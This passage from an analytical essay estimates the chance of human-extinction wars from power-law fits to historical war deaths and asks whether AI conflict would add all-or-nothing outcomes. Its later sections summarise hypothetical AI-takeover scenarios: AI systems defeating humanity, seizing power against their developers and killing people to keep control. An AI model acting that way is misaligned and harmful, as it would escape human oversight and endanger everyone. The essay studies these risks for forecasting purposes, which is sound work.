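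These figures count only battle deaths, but a war on this scale would also kill civilians. If it killed as many civilians as combatants, 4 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction, and Clauset's curve would give a chance of about 5 in 10,000. If it killed three civilians for every combatant, roughly the ratio in the Second World War, the curve would give about 7 in 10,000.

The extrapolation assumes that the same share of wars grow tenfold at every scale. On Clauset's curve, about 30% of wars that kill 80,000 people go on to kill 800,000, so about 30% of wars that kill 800 million would go on to kill everyone. About 30% of those would then go on to kill 80 billion, more people than exist. The curve must therefore bend somewhere, and it could do so well before a war kills everyone. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours objected to Clare's estimate on these grounds, saying that a war would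 be unlikely to continue once it had killed 90% of the population.

### What a limit on deaths changes

Cirillo and Taleb found a way to build the limit into the mathematics. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, they let $H$ be the world's population, $L$ the smallest conflict considered and $Y$ the number of deaths in a conflict. They then replace $Y$ with

$$Z = L - H\ln\left(\frac{H-Y}{H-L}\right)$$

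For conflicts that kill a small part of humanity, $Z$ is almost the same as $Y$, but $Z$ grows much faster as $Y$ approaches $H$. With a population of 7.2 billion, a conflict with 10 million deaths has a $Z$ of about 10 million, while one that kills 90% of humanity has a $Z$ of about 16.6 billion. If everyone dies, $Z$ is infinite. Because $Z$ has no upper limit, researchers can describe it with the usual heavy-tailed curves and then convert the results back into deaths.

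A study of 565 conflicts since the first century scaled each death toll up to the world population of 2015 and fitted a tail exponent of about 0.63. Conflicts with at least 145,000 scaled deaths averaged 18 million. The fitted curve implies a true average of 37 million, because it allows for very large conflicts that are absent from the record so far.

The limit makes the average finite, but it does not make near-extinction especially rare. With the published parameters, about 1 in 440 of these conflicts would kill at least half of humanity, 1 in 930 at least 90%, and 1 in 1,440 at least 99%. Nearly a third of the conflicts that killed at least half of humanity would therefore kill at least 99%. This happens because the formula moves all the sizes that an unlimited curve would put above the world's population to just below it. The deadliest conflict in the data relative to world population,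 the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed 19% of the people then alive. A different formula could fit the same data and give very different odds for conflicts near the limit.

The largest wars can matter a great deal even if they are improbable, a point the economist Robin Hanson made about many kinds of disasters in a 2008 chapter on social collapse and human extinction. Most of the expected harm comes from the largest events if the tail exponent is below 1, and from smaller events if it is above 1. With Clauset's exponent and a hard limit of 8 billion deaths, about two-thirds of all expected deaths would come from wars that kill more than 800 million people, a toll no war has ever reached.

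Hanson was also concerned that a disaster could bring down economies and institutions, and that the collapse could kill more people than the disaster itself. A war might then end in extinction after directly killing only half of humanity. Under a power law, this hardly changes the estimate, since a war with 4 billion deaths is only about 1.4 times as likely as one with 8 billion. If the curve instead falls steeply in that range, extinction through collapse could be much more likely than extinction through direct deaths alone.

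### Grilo's fits to yearly deaths

Vasco Grilo thought Clare's estimate far too high. He measured combatant deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population. He used annual deaths because a war could kill 8 billion people over a century without ending the species, since children would be born in the meantime. He kept the worst 10% of years, assumed combatants made up half of all deaths, and fitted 111 types of curve from a standard software library.

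The power law gave an extinction risk of 0.0122% a year, almost identical to the 0.0124% implied by Clare's forecast. A closely related curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, gave exactly zero. Under this curve, the chance that a value exceeds the threshold by at least $w$ is

$$\left(1 + \frac{\xi w}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ sets the shape. When $\xi$ is positive, the far tail is a power law with exponent $1/\xi$. When $\xi$ is negative, the chance reaches zero at $w = -\sigma/\xi$ and stays zero for larger $w$. A result of exactly zero means the best fit put this limit below the world's population.

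A theorem supports using the generalised Pareto. For a wide range of distributions, the values above a threshold approach it as the threshold rises. But this holds only in the limit, and Clauset, who commented on a draft, told Grilo that nobody can say how close the war data are to that limit. Grilo also fitted the curve to the logarithms of deaths, and he acknowledges in a footnote that the theorem does not require them to follow it.

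His preferred figure was the median estimate from the 100 best-fitting curves, about 6 in 100 trillion a year. But the curves fit too similarly to rank. More than 100 of them explained at least 99.7% of the variation, and their estimates ranged from zero to above 1% a year.

Grilo repeated the analysis in *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), this time using a catalogue of conflicts from 1400 to 2000 that includes civilian deaths. The power law and the generalised Pareto ranked in the opposite order from before.

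| Data | Curve | Extinction risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1816–2014, worst 10% of years | Power law | 0.0122% |
| 1816–2014, worst 10% of years | Generalised Pareto | 0 |
| 1816–2014, worst 10% of years | Median of 100 curves | 6 in 100 trillion |
| 1816–2014, worst 10% of years | Mean of the same 100 curves | 0.132% |
| 1400–2000, worst 10% of years | Power law | 0 |
| 1400–2000, worst 10% of years | Generalised Pareto | 0.035% |
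| 1400–2000, worst 48% of years | Power law | About 0.012% |
| 1400–2000, worst 32 years | Power law | 9 in a trillion |

Grilo puts most weight on the power laws fitted to the very worst years, since those are closest to extinction. A sample of 32 years is probably too small for this, although Grilo considers it large enough. In each of the worst 30 or so years, war killed between about 0.6% and 1% of the world population, and the worst of all fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War. Many of the 32 data points may therefore come from the same war. A long war that kills a similar share of humanity each year produces a cluster of similar values, and any curve fitted to that cluster will drop steeply beyond it.

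The height of the cluster is also partly a guess. Early records are incomplete, so Grilo scaled them up using rough figures from Peter Brecke, who compiled the catalogue and warned that the figures were little better than wild guesses. The correction multiplies deaths in the 1630s by about 12, and without it the worst years are those of the World Wars.

### Whether to take the median or the mean

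Clare accepted that his estimate had been too high and that he should have given more weight to other curves. But he thought Grilo's estimate of 6 in 100 trillion a year was too low. It implies about one extinction-level war every 16 trillion years, which Clare found hard to reconcile with a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads, research on biological weapons and growing military interest in AI. He also objected to treating each year as an independent draw, since large wars last several years.

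Another commenter objected to the median. If ten curves fit equally well and each has a 10% chance of being the only right one, the overall risk is the average of their ten estimates, so a single curve with a heavy tail can dominate it. Grilo accepted this in theory but preferred the median in practice, because the exact values of the low estimates barely affect an average and because medians have done better than means on the forecasting site Metaculus.

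The case for the average seems stronger here, but the average should weight each curve by how plausibly it describes war, which a simple average of 100 curves from a software library doesn't do. Even a 1% weight on the power law contributes a risk of about 1 in a million a year, some 20 million times Grilo's preferred figure. Anyone who accepts Grilo's figure therefore has to be almost certain that the power law is wrong.

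Grilo's best argument against the power law is that a risk of 0.0122% a year requires about a 15% chance of extinction in any year in which war kills at least a tenth of humanity, which he thought far too high. This argument does not depend on how one averages. Clare called the 15% figure high but "perhaps not ludicrously high", and suggested that his own estimate might be about ten times too large.

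### Reasons the largest wars may be rarer

A good reason to expect the curve to bend would help more than another fit to the data. In *Power Laws, Scaling, and Fractals*, Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky offer two such reasons. They plotted wars since 1816 on logarithmic axes and found that the largest fell below the line that the rest followed.

One explanation is what they call the "democratization" of war. As a war drags on, it draws in more of the population, and more people have a reason to want it to end. Their main example is Germany between 1916 and 1918, which had strikes, factory sabotage, food shortages and a naval mutiny. The other explanation is that the international system is finite. It has only so many states, alliances and weapons, and a command can manage only so many fronts at once.

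Their numerical evidence is weaker than these explanations. For the 13 largest international wars, the slope was 0.55, almost the same as Clauset's 0.53 and Richardson's 0.54. If the largest wars depart from the fitted line, it may be because the small wars make the line too shallow. Only civil wars had a clearly steeper slope, 1.09, which fits the finding in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* that civil wars tend to de-escalate once they become very large.

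Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky also estimated a maximum size for civil wars, about 2.3 million battle deaths, by extending the fitted line until it reached a count of one war. But that is roughly the largest war one would expect in a list of that length, so a longer list would give a larger "maximum". They used the same method to estimate that the longest possible gap between the starts of very large international wars was 25 to 30 years. The last such war on their list, between Iran and Iraq, began in 1980, and no comparable war between states seems to have begun until Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine 42 years later.

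AI could weaken both limits, since machines do not strike or mutiny and AI systems might manage more fronts than a human staff could. But people could still overthrow a government that refused to make peace. Neither limit would restrain a nuclear war much, because it could be over before public opinion formed.

### Whether weapons used to set the limit

Clare and Rani Martin considered a different kind of limit, which is whether armies have ever had the means to kill everyone. In the nineteenth century they clearly did not. The Paraguayan War killed about 5% of the combined population of the four countries involved, but further escalation could not have spread it to Europe or Asia. Cirillo and Taleb make the same point about Rome, whose wars could devastate Gaul without affecting Australia.

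Clare and Martin think this limit may no longer exist. Whether nuclear war could cause extinction is disputed, mainly because the effects of smoke on the climate are uncertain. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 45% chance of more than 4 billion deaths if at least 1,000 warheads were detonated, which Clare and Martin thought too high. The forecast on a similar question was only a 2% chance of extinction. An engineered disease released in a war might also cause extinction.

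They think autonomous systems could be even more frightening. States would probably develop military AI in secret, connect it to drones and missiles, and use it in complicated, hostile environments where it could fail. They see no strong reason to think there is an upper limit on how many people could die in a war with AI commanders or widespread autonomous weapons. Grilo would classify the possibility of AI systems killing everyone as a risk from AI, separate from great-power war.

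About a third of the wars on the standard list took place before 1900. If the technology of the time would have stopped those wars well short of extinction, a curve fitted to them could bend because of a limit that no longer exists, and choosing a different curve would not fix this. One reader of Grilo's analysis took the objection further, pointing out that, by the same reasoning, deaths in traffic and factory accidents could "show" that AI, being another kind of machine, will never kill many people. Grilo replied that past wars are a much closer guide to future wars than car accidents are to advanced AI.

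He also doubts that better weapons have made war more dangerous overall. Weapons improved enormously between 1400 and 2000, yet the share of humanity killed in conflict each year shows no upward trend. By his figures, the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since 1962. This is reasonable evidence that capability alone does not determine how many people die, but it is weaker evidence about how bad the worst war could be.

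Clare and Martin's argument that armies could kill everyone removes one reason for the curve to stop, but it does not show that the curve continues at the same slope. Killing the last billion people might require a persistence that no government would have any reason to show.

### How much depends on sizes with no data

The table below uses Clauset's curve up to a certain size of war. Beyond that, wars become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, instead of 3.4 times rarer. The four versions are identical for every size of war on record, so the data are no evidence for one over another.

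| Where the curve steepens | Chance that a war kills 8 billion | Chance of such a war by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| At the size of the Second World War | 1 in 26 million | 0.00015% |
| At 10 times that size | 1 in 900,000 | 0.004% |
| At 100 times that size | 1 in 30,000 | 0.13% |
| Nowhere | 1 in 3,000 | 1.3% |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of almost 9,000. Waiting for more data would not help much, because a war ten times the size of the Second World War would occur only about once in 740 years even if the curve never steepens. Clauset's own published extrapolation stops at a war with a billion battle deaths, which under his model has an even chance of happening within 1,339 years. He told Grilo that calculations about extinction could be useful as thought experiments, but that nobody should believe they are accurate.

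Data on other disasters show how soon an extrapolation can fail. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* found that for catastrophes of all kinds with death rates of at least 1%, frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the death rate. Those with a 1% death rate happen about 0.02 times a year, and those with a 10% death rate about 0.002 times. Extending this rule down tenfold, to a death rate of 0.1%, predicts 0.2 a year, but the observed figure is 0.08. Extending it up tenfold, to a death rate of 100%, predicts 0.0002 a year, and there is no observed figure for comparison.

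Most of the ways AI might change war would affect the estimate less than a shift in the point where the curve steepens. Doubling the number of wars roughly doubles the risk. Lowering the tail exponent from 0.53 to 0.37, as might happen if fighting became twice as fast and peacemaking did not, raises the chance that a given war reaches extinction scale about ninefold if the curve never steepens, and about three or four times if it steepens at the size of the Second World War. Moving the point where it steepens from 10 to 100 times the size of that war raises the chance about 30 times. AI could therefore affect the risk of extinction most by removing whatever now keeps the largest wars from growing, and the historical record contains almost no information about what that is.

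## Whether AI conflict would add a separate class of total outcomes

A war that killed everyone might have a cause that plays no part in smaller wars, rather than being an ordinary war that kept growing. If so, we could learn little from the sizes of past wars about how often such a war would happen, even if a curve fitted those sizes well. Many people who worry about AI expect something of this kind, so it is a serious alternative to the view that wars of all sizes lie on one continuum.

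### Two sources of war on one list

Statisticians call a distribution that combines two sources a mixture. Suppose that wars above Clauset's threshold mostly follow his power law, but that a share $q$ of them kill everyone for a separate reason. For any size $x$ up to the whole population, the chance that one of these wars reaches $x$ is

$$P(X \ge x) = (1-q)\left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-0.53} + q$$

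Raising $q$ from zero to 1% would increase the share of these wars that kill 8 billion people from about 6 in 10,000 to about 106 in 10,000. The share reaching a million deaths would rise only from 7.2% to 8.2%, a difference too small to detect in a list of 51 wars.

The absence of a total war from the list is also weak evidence against a separate class of total outcomes. If each of the 51 wars had carried an independent 1% risk of killing everyone, there would still have been about a 60% chance that none of them did. Most of those wars took place before anyone had the means to kill everyone, and nobody could have compiled the list if one of them had.

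### Outliers beyond the power law

In *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2009) uses the term "dragon-kings" for events too large to fit the power law that smaller events of the same kind follow. One of his examples is French city sizes, which follow a power law except for Paris, which is several times too large. Another is a material under strain, where the small cracks follow a power law but the final break releases many times more energy than any earlier crack. In each case, something amplifies the largest event but does not act fully on the others.

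Sornette's stock market example is probably the most useful for thinking about war. The Nasdaq index falls 10% in a day about once every four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would happen about once in 4 million years, but several crashes of that size have occurred in recent decades. During a crash, one loss helps cause the next. Escalation could work the same way if autonomous weapons reacted to one another. A model built from ordinary years of fighting would then underestimate the worst wars.

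*Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) reviews several other mechanisms. In one simulation, springs connect sliding blocks. Loose springs produce slips of many sizes, but stiff ones make the blocks move together, and slips of the whole system become far more common than one would expect from the smaller slips. Experiments on epilepsy showed a similar change. Seizures in 9 rats given a low dose of a convulsant drug followed a power law, while those in 19 rats given the highest tolerable dose included an extra group of very large seizures.

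Two of the mechanisms have fairly direct counterparts in AI conflict. One comes from a model of a crowded market, in which many traders hold the same strategy and all act at once when it starts to succeed. Countries that relied on copies of one AI system could also act all at once. The other comes from data on citations of 418,438 physics papers. Random ups and downs dominated the growth of most papers' citations, but the few papers with more than about 1,500 citations gained them much more steadily, and there were more of these papers than the power law predicts. Past wars have been about as likely to calm down as to intensify from one year to the next. If AI made escalation steady, there might also be more very large wars than the power law predicts.

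None of this is evidence that wars already include such outliers. Sornette himself lists wars among the phenomena that follow ordinary power laws, with a tail exponent of about 0.4. The Second World War is also consistent with Clauset's curve, which predicts about 0.8 wars of at least that size in a list of this length.

### Why the class would be hard to detect

No single method finds dragon-kings in every kind of data. *Robust Statistical Tests of Dragon-Kings beyond Power Law Distributions* (2011) proposes two tests meant to detect even a single dragon-king in a small sample. One test compares the average logarithm of the suspected outliers with that of the other observations. The tests identify London and Moscow as dragon-kings among the cities of their countries, but find none in Germany.

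Whether an extreme event counts as a dragon-king, an outlier beyond the range that a fitted curve allows, can depend on which data the researcher uses to fit the curve. *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) found that most of the largest tenth of runs of losses on the Nasdaq were outliers when the curve was fitted to all the runs, but none were when it was fitted only to the largest losses. Researchers have far more data on earthquakes than on wars, yet *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) describes a continuing debate about whether any earthquakes are dragon-kings.

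Clauset's power law for war sizes has such a heavy tail that almost any size of war is compatible with it. In a sample of 51 wars drawn from it, the largest would exceed 3 billion deaths about 5% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a war would have to kill about 3 billion people before anyone could call it too large for the power law.

Sornette hopes to recognise dragon-kings by their causes instead, since a different mechanism may give different warning signs. He and his colleagues published a warning in June 2008 that the rise in oil prices was unsustainable, and prices collapsed from July. But researchers learned what bubbles look like by studying many of them, and they have no wars between AI-armed actors to study for equivalent signs.

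### The argument that outcomes would be all or nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known version of this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers using current methods cannot control what a superintelligent AI would want, and that such an AI could defeat humanity and would then use the Earth's matter and energy in ways people could not survive. In their account, this would happen regardless of which country built the AI or who was winning a war at the time.

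Much of the book's reasoning about a conflict between AI and humanity also applies to a war among several AI-armed actors. A large enough lead in AI could let one of them disable its rivals' weapons before they could respond. In past wars, even the winner usually lacked the strength to occupy every enemy or the money to keep fighting. A winner with a decisive lead in AI would face neither limit, and could turn a few months' advantage into permanent control.

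An AI system might also have little reason to stop early. A government usually accepts a partial victory because more fighting would kill more of its people and cost more money. An AI system has no population to protect, and any rival it spared could recover and fight again. That makes complete victory look safer than a settlement, particularly if the winner's lead might not last.

People could die even if no side wanted to kill them. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament raised the argument, summarised by Rose Hadshar, that AI systems might fight each other for resources with humans as collateral damage. If the fighting ruined farmland or power supplies everywhere, people could die whichever side won.

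### The argument for intermediate outcomes

The argument for a separate class of total outcomes assumes that one side wins completely. If the actors stay close in strength, each can keep some forces out of reach and make complete victory very difficult. Defeats can then be partial and of any size. A state could lose a province or most of its computing power and still survive, and an AI system could lose its data centres in one country and keep running in another.

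Fearon's bargaining argument also applies during a war, when there is usually some way to divide what remains that both sides would prefer to more fighting. A side that could still do serious damage would have something to bargain with. But a settlement depends on its rival keeping the deal, which is least likely when one side is gaining strength relative to the other.

Deterrence is a more doubtful argument for a continuum. The threat of retaliation can lead both sides to limit a war, as it did in Korea. But it can also prevent limited wars from starting, leaving mainly small clashes and the rare occasions when deterrence fails completely. Extreme disasters would then be less common, but there would be a gap between them and the small clashes, which is inconsistent with a continuum.

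Killing every last person is also difficult. Forecasters in the tournament pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little incentive to make the effort to reach them. This is a good reason to expect survivors, but it gives little support for expecting a moderate disaster, because a war that left 10 million survivors out of 8 billion people would still have killed about 99.9% of humanity.

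### Deaths after an AI takeover

Even a complete AI victory might not kill everyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt supposes that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about 50% of people would then die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

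He thinks AI systems might kill people to take or keep power, because they want to kill for its own sake, or as a by-product of industrial expansion, for example by boiling the oceans. He estimates that expansion is the largest source of extinction risk, at about 15%. If expansion does not cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average. The toll could range from almost nobody to most of humanity, and he expects it to be higher if the AI systems are weaker, since they would be less sure of winning without mass killing.

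Human survival depends heavily on whether the AI systems care about it at all. Keeping people alive would probably delay the systems' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Even a tiny preference for human survival could therefore be enough for them to do it, and Greenblatt thinks they are about 85% likely to have some such motive. One reader replied that 10–15% was the most he could justify. By Greenblatt's reasoning, a figure that low would make extinction the usual result. Because such a small preference can decide whether billions of people live or die, outcomes tend towards the two extremes.

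Competition could make this worse. If several AI systems were racing to expand and couldn't coordinate, one that slowed down to spare people might fall behind those that didn't. Rough parity between the systems may therefore help keep battle outcomes varied while making the aftermath more dangerous for everyone else.

In a separate online discussion, Greenblatt considered how wars with weapons of mass destruction, mass killing by AI systems trying to keep control, or extreme environmental damage might kill around a billion people. He guessed, with low confidence, that deaths from such causes might follow a log-normal distribution centred on about 1 billion. For comparison, a war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would kill about 300 million people today. Such disasters would be far larger than ordinary wars, but they would fill the gap between those wars and extinction.

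Greenblatt's estimates for a takeover also resemble the war tail. If Clauset's curve continued to the size of the world's population and everything beyond it counted as extinction, about 30% of wars that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. The average toll of these wars would be 52% of humanity. The match is partly a coincidence, because a takeover might kill far fewer than a tenth. But it means that a large share of total outcomes among the worst disasters is not, on its own, evidence of a separate cause.

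The essay does not estimate how likely a takeover is. If the chance of extinction after a takeover is 25%, a takeover would have to be more than about 5% likely by 2100 to add as much extinction risk as the 1.3% from extending Clauset's curve without a bend. If the curve steepens at ten times the size of the Second World War, a takeover chance of about 0.02% would be enough to match the lower risk from war. Takeover can therefore form a separate class at a lower probability if one doubts the far tail of the war curve.

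### What experts expect

The newest forecasts come from *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert estimate was 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The survey did not report a figure for extinction.

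The survey's median expert also gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a much smaller disaster by 2050, one with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such disasters happen at random, that implies an average of about one by 2050. If their sizes followed the war tail from 50 deaths upwards, the chance of a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by then would be about 0.015%. The experts' figures were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress, roughly 70 to 340 times as high.

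This is weak evidence that experts expect very large AI disasters to have causes that smaller ones lack. It is weak because people find it hard to distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance, and because the tail of the war-size distribution may not apply to events with 50 deaths. The forecasters also most often expected the smaller events to come from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

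Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to asking for a distribution of sizes. They asked 272 experts for the probabilities of five levels of harm, from minor to catastrophic. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the experts thought 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if nobody acted to reduce them over the next five years. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. But the top level starts at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, so the answers don't show whether an expert expected a million deaths or extinction.

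The 2022 tournament did cover extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. Its participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions. The table gives their median forecasts for 2100 and the ratio between them. Over the same tenfold range, Clauset's curve without a bend gives a ratio of 3.4.

| Cause and forecasters | More than 10% die | Extinction | Ratio |
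|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| AI, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |
| AI, experts best at predicting others' forecasts | 3% | 0.24% | 12.5 |
| AI, superforecasters best at predicting others' forecasts | 1.82% | 0.088% | 21 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 54 |

If a separate class of total outcomes dominated the risk, the ratio would be close to 1, because nearly every catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill everyone. None of these ratios is that low. The AI experts' ratio is near that of the war tail, and the others are higher, which means the probability falls faster between catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters seem to expect limits on a nuclear catastrophe that would not apply to an AI catastrophe, since they rated nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity but AI about five times as likely to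 cause extinction.

The comparison with war is rough, partly because the forecasts also cover accidents, engineered diseases and takeovers. Each ratio divides one median by another, so it may not match what any single forecaster believed. The ratio of 3.4 for war is also an extrapolation. If the war curve steepened before reaching a tenth of humanity, as in the examples where wars become 100 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, the ratio for war would be 100. An AI ratio of 4 would then look like a large excess of total outcomes.

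The ratio also doesn't show how often AI catastrophes would kill more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone. If three-quarters of AI catastrophes killed between 10% and 20% of people and the rest killed everyone, the ratio would be 4, with a gap between 20% and 100%. On the war curve, 43% of wars that killed a tenth of humanity would kill at least half. A question about the death of half of humanity would help distinguish the two possibilities.

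It is hard to know how far to trust these forecasts. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, for example, had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But accuracy on these questions barely correlated with views about long-term risk, so it gives little reason to side with either group.

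### Comparisons from outside war

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. Five were wars, eight were famines and four were epidemics. Across all causes, frequency falls more steeply with size than it does for wars, so the full record gives less support than the war record to the idea that total outcomes would be frequent.

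Extinctions of other species suggest when the pattern might fail. Most predators do not wipe out their prey, because the prey adapt and the predators starve if the prey become too rare. Humans were an exception because they arrived in places where animals had no defences against them, and could live on other food while one species died out. About 34% of mammal species, including nearly all the large ones in some regions, disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, although a changing climate contributed.

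How large a disaster AI conflict could cause depends largely on whether AI systems still need people. While humans run the mines, power stations and chip factories, an AI system that killed everyone would soon stop working, much as a predator starves without prey. Once machines could do that work, this limit would disappear.

Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* combines several kinds of comparison, including new species, powerful organisations and threatening inventions. It estimates a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6 that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. It also estimates that such AI would control between 5% and 60% of humanity's present resources.

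The estimate from inventions shows how much such figures owe to their assumptions. If $n$ inventions once seemed to threaten extinction and none caused it, the method puts the chance for the next one at

$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

With 12 such inventions, the answer is 3.8%. It depends only on how many inventions the researcher counts and on the 0.5, which stands for what one believed before looking at any of them.

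The distinction between control and extinction is better supported, because it holds in very different cases. Governments control a large share of national wealth without killing their citizens, and humans use much of the Earth's land while most other species survive. AI could therefore add a separate class of conflicts that end in total defeat without also adding a class that kill everyone.

### Which observations would favour each view

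Wars that stopped partway would be strong evidence against the more extreme all-or-nothing views. If half of the AI conflicts that kill a million people went on to kill everyone, five in a row would stop short only 3% of the time, compared with 96% under Clauset's curve. But if the separate risk were only 1% per conflict, all five would stop short about 91% of the time, so seeing them do so would be little evidence against that risk. At the historical rate, five interstate wars of that size would also take more than two centuries to occur.

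Changes in how conflicts grow could give earlier evidence. Past interstate wars did not become more likely to intensify as they got larger. If conflicts that relied heavily on AI did, that would suggest a separate class. Simulated crises would also suggest one if they either ended without escalating much or went to the top of the scale, provided the mix of scenarios was realistic and the result held across different AI models.

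Complete victory would be more plausible if one side's lead in AI grew from months to years, or if it showed that it could disable an opponent's nuclear forces. If rivals repeatedly closed such leads, or if ceasefires held after one side had gained an advantage in AI, that would be evidence that outcomes still lie on a continuum. The most worrying development would be factories and power stations that could run and repair themselves without people, because a winner that owned them could survive without anyone else.
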